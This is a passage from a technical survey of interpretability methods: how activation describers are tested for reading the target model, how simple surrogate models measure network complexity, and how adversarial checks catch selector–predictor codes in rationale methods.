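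Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step procedure also averaged 64% over the six tasks, so it is possible to match a LatentQA describer by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge. Li and colleagues don't claim that describers work this way, only that these tests can't show whether they do.

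So they built PersonaQA, a set of facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, that only the target learns. In the original version, the facts fit stereotypes about the names. A second version shuffles the facts, and a third uses made-up words for them. The prompt contains the person's name but not the facts. The table shows the average accuracy over six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B.

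| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version, which removes the stereotypes, suggests that the 33% is not evidence of knowledge read from the target. When given activations from the shuffled target, the describers produced answers that matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the facts the target had learned. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because there are few of each to choose from and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

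The failure on made-up words is inconclusive by itself, because the layer may not hold the facts in a readable form. On a related version with 200 people, a linear probe reached only about 25%. Li and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which the describer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA describer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain part of this, but even the guesses had to come from the describer.

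Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own test. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, since the original data were not public, and gave their oracle the activations for "My name is" followed by the name. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all the training data, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. This is better evidence than a currency question, because neither the input nor the oracle's training contained the facts. However, the 5% comes from an untrained oracle, which may also be worse at guessing a likely food or sport, so some of the gain may reflect better guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the input text, and proposes better training data and activations from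 several layers.

Bazzani and Mossing offer another kind of reply. They had Qwen3-8B estimate an author's age or native language, or the period of a book, either from the text itself or from descriptions of its activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. A text-only comparison like Li and colleagues' would therefore not match the describer here. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either input. The information was therefore in the text, and the describer may have learned to draw inferences that Qwen doesn't make when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 result by Karvonen and others on predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than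 a baseline given only the transcript.

An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a description comes from the layer or from the describer. The target had been trained on fictional documents about an Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The describer sometimes named the study even on generic prompts. The describer's own training texts didn't mention the study, but it had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the knowledge. The finding is useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker as evidence about the layer. Still, a describer trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations contributed.

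### Changing the activations and keeping the text

A convincing control has to change what the target knows while the prompt and the describer stay the same. If $A(M)$ is the accuracy of the descriptions with activations from target $M$, the relevant number is

$$A(M_{\text{with the fact}}) - A(M_{\text{without the fact}})$$

Whatever the describer supplies by itself adds equally to both terms and cancels out. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison for a describer that knew the invented facts. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA describer scored 24% with a target that also knew the facts and 27% with one that didn't, while Patchscopes scored 35% and 37%. The two runs may not have tested the same people, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything. Karvonen and colleagues' 14% would be easier to interpret next to the same trained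 oracle's score on the model before fine-tuning. A describer can usually be moved between such versions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained for one model lose little explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

Li and colleagues suggest a variant that needs no fine-tuning. It collects inputs on which the target and the describer give different answers, then checks whether the describer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate concepts and swaps the activation to test whether the concepts' ranking changes to match. Bazzani and Mossing add a known direction for one of 58 concepts to the target's activations and check whether the description mentions that concept. The text gives no hint of the concept,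 so a correct mention must come from the activations. But an injected direction can be stronger and cleaner than anything the model produces by itself, so success on this test doesn't guarantee that the describer reads ordinary activations equally well.

A description can also come from the layer but concern something that doesn't affect the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for effects by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

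Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might have promoted that word without changing any plan. In a second experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more frequent, and randomly changing the activations had less effect. This edit didn't name the answer, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

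## Simple surrogate models as a measure of complexity

Nobody can check a describer's reasoning by hand, because it is itself a large network, but a person can check a decision tree with three questions. Several explainability scores therefore rate a network by the complexity of the simplest surrogate that reaches a required fidelity.

### Fidelity against complexity

Take a family of surrogates $\mathcal{G}$, such as decision trees, and a measure $\Omega(g)$ of each surrogate's complexity. For a tree, this could be its depth, the largest number of questions on the way to an answer. The complexity of network $f$ at a required fidelity $\varphi$ is then

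$$C_f(\varphi) = \min\,\{\,\Omega(g) : g \in \mathcal{G},\ \text{fidelity}(g) \ge \varphi\,\}$$

Suppose two equally accurate networks, A and B, approve or reject loans. An analyst fits decision trees of increasing depth to each network's answers and measures the trees' fidelity on new applications.

| Depth of tree | Fidelity to A | Fidelity to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
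| 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

At a required fidelity of 0.90, network A needs a tree of depth 2 and network B a tree of depth 6, so A counts as more explainable. At 0.98, B counts as more explainable, because a tree of depth 8 reaches that fidelity for B and none of the trees does for A. Network A follows a short rule with scattered exceptions, while B follows a long rule with very few. The row for depth 0 is a control. A tree without questions always gives the more common answer, which agrees with both networks on 60% of applications.

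The measured complexity also depends on the family of surrogates. A network that approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt applies a single inequality. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate that slanted boundary, so the network looks complex. Usable information has the same limitation, since it depends on the set of predictors.

Fidelity alone is not enough, because a copy of the network has perfect fidelity. We could rewrite the toy fish classifier exactly as a tree. Each of the classifier's 150 hidden units either passes on a positive total or outputs zero, and once we know which units are on, the totals behind the three class scores are weighted sums of pixels. The tree would have a fidelity of 1 but explain nothing, because following it could take up to 150 questions in a row, each about a weighted sum of 4,096 pixels. Huber (2025) notes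 that methods for turning networks into trees typically lack exactness, scalability or interpretability as the networks grow.

### Average path length

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, developed a score of this kind for networks that make yes-or-no predictions. They wanted people to be able to work through a prediction step by step in a reasonable time. They fit a decision tree $T_\theta$ to the answers of a network with weights $\theta$, count the questions between the start of the tree and the answer for each of $N$ training inputs, and take the average:

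$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(T_\theta, x_n)$$

They prefer average path length to the total number of questions in the tree, because a large tree can still be quick to use if only unusual inputs need its long branches. Suppose one tree gives 80% of patients an answer after one question and the rest after six. Its average path length is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and its depth is 6. A second tree asks every patient three questions, so its average path length and depth are both 3. The first tree is simpler by average path length, and the second is simpler by depth.

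The formula has no term for fidelity, so Wu and colleagues rely on the tree-fitting procedure, with its settings fixed, to make the tree follow the network closely. One setting is the minimum number of training examples at each leaf, or end point, of the tree. It was 5 in the 2017 paper and 1,000 for the real-world data in a longer version, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019). With a minimum of 1,000, no smaller group can have its own leaf, so a network could treat a small group of patients in a peculiar way without making its tree any longer.

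### Training for a short tree

Wu and colleagues did not stop at measuring. Networks with quite different weights often predict equally well, so training might be able to find one that is also simple. Tree regularisation adds the score to the training objective,

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{n} L\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big) + \alpha\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss and a larger $\alpha$ puts more pressure on the network to have a short tree.

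Gradient descent can't minimise $\Omega$ directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly, so the score gives no useful direction for improvement. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network, $\hat\Omega$, to predict the score from the weights of the first. (They call it a surrogate too, but it stands in for the score and not for the network under study.) Given $J$ sets of weights with known path lengths, it minimises

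$$\min_\xi\ \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(\theta_j) - \hat\Omega(\theta_j;\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\|\xi\|_2^2$$

where $\xi$ stands for its own weights. This network is smooth, so its output can replace $\Omega$ in the objective. Each training step of the main network supplies only one new example, which is too few early on. Wu and colleagues add random weights and weights from unregularised training runs, and they discard old examples as the main network moves away from them. They retrained the second network only every 25 passes through the data, which kept the extra cost to about 4% on a speech task. The method worked for networks with hundreds of units, which is very small by current standards.

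Wu and colleagues showed the effect of tree regularisation on a toy problem. They generated 500 points on a square and labelled them by whether they lay above a parabola, with some noise near the curve. Strong penalties on the size of the weights, the usual way of simplifying a network, flattened the boundary into a straight line that classified poorly. Tree regularisation produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, which classified better and which a short decision tree can reproduce. The true boundary is a smooth curve, so the steps come from using a tree as the surrogate in the score. A network trained for the score therefore resembles the surrogate more than the data require.

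The main experiments used recurrent networks, which process measurements one time step at a time. One dataset had hourly readings of 35 vital signs and laboratory values for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At average path lengths between 2 and 10, tree-regularised networks had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with penalties on their weights. They also usually did better than decision trees of similar path length trained directly on the data.

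These comparisons combine the network's accuracy with the tree's simplicity. A doctor who works through the tree gets the tree's answer, and across 12 prediction tasks the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. The network's AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the tree predicts. The fidelities would also be easier to judge if they were reported alongside the fidelity of a constant prediction. If a network predicts survival in 90% of cases, a tree that always predicts survival has a fidelity of 0.90.

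Wu and colleagues showed two of the trees to a specialist in sepsis treatment. He found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used four measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. However, the tree for a smaller network predicting the same outcome had a fidelity of 0.81, the lowest of the 12, so some of the odd branches may not reflect how the network makes its predictions.

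One tree may not be enough for a complicated task. In the 2019 version, experts can divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and the training objective rewards a short tree in each. A reader then needs only one short tree to follow the prediction for a given patient, but several to understand the whole network. Another option is to have a simpler model do most of the predicting. Wu and colleagues combined a recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each time step to one of a few states. The combination predicted ventilation with an AUROC of 0.88 at an average path length of 28, while the recurrent network alone needed 60. The path length of 28 doesn't include the effort of understanding the Markov model.

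### Choosing between networks

A bank choosing between several networks may want to know in advance how often, and how easily, it could explain their decisions to customers. Zhang, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?*, propose two measurements of decision explainability for this purpose, and algorithms that evaluate them automatically on a user's network. According to an article from SMU, the Singapore university where Sun teaches, the team breaks a network's choices down into a decision tree and uses the tree's height as the measure. Height corresponds to depth in the example of networks A and B, so a few complicated cases can raise it even if most decisions are simple.

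AI Singapore's *Explaining AI in a way that isn’t all gobbledygook* describes a decision that such a tree can explain. The system rejected an applicant mainly because she already had a loan and earned less than $50,000 a year, while it approved people with similar incomes and no loan. In the same article, Sun says the aim is to find a handful of concepts that explain most decisions, "say 90%", which in the notation above means a low $C_f(0.9)$.

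Zhang and colleagues found that existing networks often scored low. They connect these low scores with adversarial examples, which are easy to generate and often hard to explain. Robust training makes such attacks harder, but it did not necessarily make the networks easier to explain.

A plausible reason is that a robust network gives the same answer when an input changes slightly, whereas a simple one can be reproduced by a tree that asks few questions across all inputs. For example, a classifier that labels points by the colour of the chessboard square they lie in is robust for most points, because those near the middle of a square keep their label if they move a little. But a tree needs three questions to find the column and three more to find the row. Conversely, a rule with a single threshold has a tree of depth 1 but is fragile if most inputs lie close to the threshold.

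Retraining the network on generated samples made its decisions easier to explain, and Sun called the results "highly encouraging". The improvement is hard to interpret, because the same algorithms produced both the samples and the score. Elazar and Goldberg's method also seemed to work, judging by its adversaries, until they tested the result with a newly trained classifier. A comparable check here would be to use a different kind of surrogate, or to have people try to predict the retrained network's decisions.

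### Surrogates that start from a hidden layer

Questions about single input features make little sense for photographs, where each feature is one pixel, and Wu and colleagues left such inputs to future work. A surrogate for an image network can start from a hidden layer instead. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, choose several layers and train an encoder for each. The encoder for layer $j$ compresses the activations and gives the probability that a picture belongs to each of a small number of clusters $z_k^j$, which are groups of pictures with similar activations. The surrogate then uses the share of each class among the training pictures in a cluster:

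$$p_j(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} p(y \mid z_k^j)\; p(z_k^j \mid x)$$

If a picture has a 0.7 probability of belonging to a cluster with 95% horses and a 0.3 probability of belonging to one with 40% horses, the surrogate's probability for "horse" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. The full surrogate averages these predictions over the layers.

For CIFAR-10, Liu and Arık used four layers of a 56-layer network, with 15 clusters per layer. The surrogate's fidelity on test pictures was 0.923, and its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 86.9% for the network. For the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a harder collection, fidelity dropped to 0.61. Clusters from the first chosen layer mostly grouped pictures by colour and basic shape, so a cat and a frog could fall in the same cluster. In the last layer, one cluster contained horses seen from the side and facing the same way.

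A surrogate made of sixty clusters and a table of class frequencies isn't comparable to a deep tree, even if it looks simpler. It also needs the original network to compute the activations, and then an encoder. By a late layer, the network has already mostly separated the classes, as Alain and Bengio's probes showed. High fidelity from that layer therefore shows that a few groups are enough to summarise the last steps, but it doesn't explain the earlier computation.

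Liu and Arık also ran two small studies with people. In 316 trials, 18 people chose the training picture most similar to a test picture. They picked the surrogate's suggestions 130 times and pictures from the same narrow class 117 times. Then 16 people rated their trust in a network that inspects magnetic tiles for defects. Their average rating was 3.67 out of 5 when they saw the surrogate's similar pictures as evidence and 2.59 when they saw random training pictures. Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because a similar picture can make a wrong answer convincing.

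A list of concepts can take the place of the clusters. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Yeh and colleagues, scores how much of a network's prediction a set of concepts can account for. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives the main term of this completeness score as

$$S = \sup_{g}\ \Pr_{x,y}\Big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'}\ h_{y'}\big(g(c(x))\big)\Big]$$

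Here $c(x)$ lists the values of the concepts for input $x$, and $g$ approximates the layer's activations from that list alone. The rest of the network, $h$, then predicts a class from the approximated activations. The term is the highest accuracy that any $g$ can achieve. The other terms in the full score don't depend on the concepts.

With one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction $h(x)$, both coded as +1 and −1, the 2024 paper proves that no search for $g$ is necessary:

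$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = 1,-1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big|\cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell)$$

Suppose 30% of pictures show stripes. The network answers "zebra" for 90% of those and "not zebra" for 95% of the others. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.9, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.935, which equals the fidelity of the rule "zebra if striped". In this simple case, completeness is the fidelity of the best surrogate that receives only the concept. A surrogate that always answers "not zebra" would agree with the network on 69.5% of pictures, so the concept adds 24 percentage points.

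Completeness needs a limit on the number of concepts, for the same reason that fidelity needs a limit on complexity. If a layer has 50 units and the "concepts" are its values along 50 random directions, $g$ can almost always recover the activations exactly. Completeness is then at its maximum, even though none of the directions means anything to a person.

Yeh and colleagues divide the score among the concepts with ConceptSHAP, a measure based on Shapley values. A concept's share is the average amount it adds to completeness, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. Say completeness is 0.5 without concepts, 0.8 with "striped", 0.7 with "hoofed" and 0.9 with both. "Striped" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. "Hoofed" gets 0.15, and together they account for the total gain of 0.4. Two equivalent concepts receive equal shares, so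 adding a duplicate can make an important concept look less important. Yeh and colleagues also define a version for a single class, which uses only inputs from that class.

### What fidelity certifies

High fidelity does guarantee something about accuracy. A surrogate $g$ and a classifier $f$ can differ in whether they are right only on inputs where their answers differ, so

$$|\,\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f)\,| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}(g)$$

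Liu and Arık's surrogate had a fidelity of 0.923, so its accuracy had to be within 7.7 percentage points of the network's. It was 2.4 points lower. This bound loosens as fidelity falls, and it doesn't show whether the surrogate preserves the behaviour that makes the network better than a simpler model.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tests this with networks that predict a number. His linearity score is the fidelity of the best linear surrogate $g$, expressed as a share of the variation in the network's output:

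$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means that the network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. Eshbaugh first trained a network on the function $x \sin x$ with some noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data well, but its linearity score was −0.01. The function is symmetric around zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat. A low score rules out only a linear explanation, since $x \sin x$ is itself a short description.

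On data about medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.9186. Eshbaugh then compared each model's predictions with the true costs, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in costs that a model predicts.

| Model | $R^2$ on true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduces about 92% of the variation in the network's output and still predicts costs worse than an ordinary linear model. The missing 8% is about as large as the network's whole advantage over the linear model, which is 9% of the variation in costs. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity and still lose all of the network's advantage over a simpler model.

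The size of the surrogate's shortfall is suspicious, however. Let $\ell$ be the linear model trained on the true costs $y$. If $\ell$ and $g$ were both exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, then

$$R^2(\ell) - R^2(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(y)} = 0.11$$

and $\ell - g$ would be the best linear prediction of the network's errors. Adding it to the network's output would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Either the network made large errors that a linear correction could have removed, or the two linear models were not exact fits to those data. In both cases, the gap of 0.11 reflects this particular experiment and may not be typical of surrogates.

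Training a simple model on a network's outputs can also make it more accurate. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton trained a tree that makes graded decisions instead of yes-or-no ones. The tree did better on new data when trained on a network's predictions than when trained on the data directly, although it remained less accurate than the network. The network's predicted probabilities gave the tree more information than the labels alone.

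Eshbaugh's other experiment shows how fidelity changes with the inputs. He trained a network to predict California house prices on data from only the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it and its linear surrogate on the lowest and highest tenths too.

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
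| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The linearity score is nearly the same for middle and high incomes, but the network predicts better than the surrogate at middle incomes and worse at high incomes. The network extrapolated badly at high incomes, yet the surrogate matched its outputs about as closely as it did at middle incomes. The score from the middle group would have been misleading for low incomes, even as a measure of how closely the surrogate matches the network.

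Average fidelity also doesn't show where the surrogate and the network disagree. A loan surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 contradicts the network on 5% of applications, and all of those could come from one small group of applicants. Another surrogate with the same fidelity might disagree with the network about different people. Random test inputs may include too few members of such a group to reveal the problem, but an adversarial model can search for the disagreements directly.

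## Adversaries that search for what an explanation leaves out

Many explanations of single decisions select part of the input, such as a few words of a text or a few pixels of a picture. A selection can be scored by how well a model predicts the answer from it, but that score ignores the rest of the input. Since 2018, researchers have trained adversaries on the omitted part to test whether the answer can be predicted from it too.

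### How a selector and a predictor collude

In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a widely used method for classifying text with two networks. The selector marks a few words of a review, and the predictor classifies the review from those words alone. The two train together to make the predictor accurate, with penalties for marking many words or scattered ones, and nobody labels the important words in advance. Because the predictor receives nothing else, its accuracy seems to show that the marked words contain the reasons for the answer.

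However, the selector reads the whole review, so it can classify the review itself and pass on the result. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that marks a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Most reviews contain both, so the predictor can be right from a punctuation mark that explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this failure "degeneration". The selector and predictor can learn such a code without anyone designing it, because training rewards accurate predictions and short selections.

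Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such a code is the best solution to the joint training problem under fairly general conditions. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalizes each extra feature marked, the optimal selector marks at most one feature per input. They demonstrated this with L2X, a 2018 method, on pictures of handwritten digits. L2X marked one pixel out of 784, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel's position with 96.0% accuracy.

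Codes in text can be harder to spot. When Yu and colleagues trained Lei's method on reviews of beers' appearance, it tended to mark colour words such as "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews start with the colour, so the selector can use some colours to signal a positive review and others a negative one. The code worked less well on new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text.

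### The complement predictor

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which receives the review without the marked words and tries to predict the same label. Let $R$ be the marked words, $R^c$ the remaining words and $Y$ the label. The two predictors minimise their own prediction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \min_{\hat p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid R)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \min_{\hat p^c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p^c(Y \mid R^c)\big]$$

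(The paper prints both with an extra minus sign, which doesn't fit the rest of its derivation.) The selector chooses the marks $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_g \max\{\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\ 0\} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{short}} + \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{together}}$$

The second term becomes zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by a margin $h$. The last two terms penalise selections that are too long or too fragmented. Under the punctuation code, every informative word stays in $R^c$, so $\mathcal{L}_c$ is about as low as $\mathcal{L}_p$ and the second term penalises the selector.

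The paper's theorem concerns selections that meet three conditions. The marked words have to predict the label as well as the full text does, the remaining words have to leave more uncertainty by at least the margin, and the selection has to be compact:

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

A selection rule that meets all three conditions is a global optimum of the selector's objective, because each term reaches its minimum when the matching condition holds. The proof assumes that both predictors have enough capacity to learn the true probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists or that training will find it.

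Yu and colleagues tested the method on the beer reviews and on sentences in which a classifier names the relation between two nouns. They also tried an "introspective" selector, which first classifies the full text and then uses that answer when choosing words. The selections averaged eight words for the reviews and six for the sentences.

| Method | Beer: marked words | Beer: remaining words | Relations: marked words | Relations: remaining words |
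|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Lei's method | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Lei's method with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Introspective with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

On the beer reviews, the introspective selector trained without an adversary scores best on the usual measure. The eight words it selects give 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the full text. But the words it leaves out give 85.8%, so they still contain nearly all the evidence. Training against the adversary lowers accuracy by 12 points on the left-out words and by 1.7 points on the selected words.

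In a separate set of reviews, people had labelled the sentences about appearance. When selectors marked 10% of the words, adding the adversary raised the share of the introspective selector's choices that fell in those sentences from 68.4% to 85.7%. Lei's original method already reached 86.1%, so the adversary helped mainly where the selector had access to the answer in advance.

Even after adversarial training, a predictor using only the words left out of the explanation reached 73.6% accuracy on beer reviews, where guessing gives about 50%. The true figure may be higher, because Yu and colleagues describe training a separate predictor on the left-out words only for the methods without an adversary. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on hidden layers, a newly trained classifier recovered information that the original adversary had missed.

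### Finding a missing input feature

A loan application with three boxes shows how the adversary's accuracy exposes an omission. The boxes record whether the applicant has an existing loan, whether their income is high, and which of two postcodes they live in. The network approves every applicant without an existing loan, half of the total, and rejects the rest. Income and postcode are unrelated to whether an applicant has an existing loan.

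| Box shown as the explanation | Accuracy from the box shown | Adversary's accuracy from the other boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing loan | 100% | 50% |
| Income if approved, postcode if rejected | 100% | 100% |
| Income | 50% | 100% |

The first two explanations have the same accuracy, and only the adversary's results distinguish them. For the third, the analyst can find the missing feature by retraining the adversary with one more box withheld. The adversary's accuracy stays at 100% without the postcode but falls to 50% without the existing loan. This method doesn't work for the second explanation, because the choice of blank box also reveals the code to the adversary.

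### Explaining a network that already exists

In Yu and colleagues' method, the selector and predictor together are the classifier. A bank that wants to explain its current network needs a version that doesn't change it. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) keeps the network $M$ fixed and uses its outputs $y = M(x)$ as the labels.

Their explainer $E$ receives the input and the network's answer, gives every input feature a score, and selects the $k$ highest. The approximator $A_s$ is a surrogate that predicts the network's answer from the selected features, while the adversary $A_u$ predicts it from the unselected ones. If $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_u$ are their average losses, training alternates between two steps:

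$$\min_{A_s,\,A_u}\ \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{E}\ \mathcal{L}_s - \mathcal{L}_u$$

In the first step, both models get better at predicting the answer. In the second, the explainer changes its selection to help the approximator and hinder the adversary. The underlying aim is to maximise the mutual information between the answer and the selected features, minus the mutual information between the answer and the remaining features.

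Liang and colleagues also argue that this discourages codes. The gaps in the adversary's input are exactly the positions the explainer selected, so a code that helps the approximator also helps the adversary. In their theorem, they claim only that training "encourages" the selected positions to be independent of the answer.

They ran the method on five two-class tasks: film reviews, handwritten 3s and 8s, items of clothing, gorillas and zebras, and phone-sensor data from players of a Tencent game, which the network uses to detect teenagers. They then measured how often the network itself, and separately a newly trained model, could recover the network's original answer from only the selected part or only the unselected part. The table shows the results for film reviews with ten selected words. VIBI is an earlier method without an adversary.

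| Method | Selected: network | Selected: new model | Unselected: network | Unselected: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 90.8% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | 98.5% | 98.7% | 59.1% | 81.8% |
| The same without the adversary | 78.3% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The last row looks like collusion. A new model recovers the answer from the ten words 99.3% of the time, but the network gives that answer for the same words only 78.3% of the time, perhaps because only the new model had a chance to learn a code. Blanking out most of a review may also contribute to the gap, since the network trained on complete reviews. With the adversary, the network's agreement rises to 98.5%. Twenty Tencent employees who read only the selected words matched the network's answer in 93.0% of cases, compared with 84.3% for VIBI.

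The results for the unselected words are less impressive. The network recovers its answer from them 59.1% of the time, little better than guessing, but a newly trained model does so 81.8% of the time, almost the same as for VIBI. New models do even better on pictures, recovering the answer 99.7% of the time for both digits and clothing and 93% for animals. Liang and colleagues point out that high values are possible because the selections are small. A digit is still legible with only 25 of its 784 pixels removed.

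### A judge that never learns the code

Instead of examining the omitted part, Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning a code in the first place. They train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which coin flips $r$ decide which features to hide. With $m(x, r)$ for the partly hidden input, the evaluator $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

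The hidden positions are unrelated to the input during training, so they contain no information about it. A perfectly trained evaluator learns the true probability of each class given any subset of features. An earlier test called ROAR lacks this protection because it retrains a model on inputs masked by the explanation method, and that model can learn to predict the class from the positions of the masked features.

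The differences were large for the handwritten digits. A classifier that received the whole picture was 97.8% accurate. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor jointly. BASE-X is a control that also trains them jointly but is otherwise optimised in the same way as REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
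|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls to roughly that of guessing among ten digits. The exact value means little, because the coin flips leave about 392 pixels visible and EVAL-X practically never trains on a picture with just one. The diagnosis still holds, since no single pixel could identify a digit with 96% accuracy by its brightness alone.

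REAL-X builds the same idea into the explanation method. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and its selector $s$ then has to find features that work for that predictor:

$$\max_{\text{selector}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda\,\|s\|_0\big]$$

where $\|s\|_0$ is the number of selected features. The selector's choices have no influence on the predictor's training, so the two can't agree on a code.

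Random masks also help with features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A jointly trained selector can select the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer the blood test result from that choice, so the test never appears in the explanation. On artificial data with a known feature of this kind, REAL-X selected it every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE.

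Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This is evidence that the selections are useful to doctors, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it supports their plausibility, not their faithfulness.

### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

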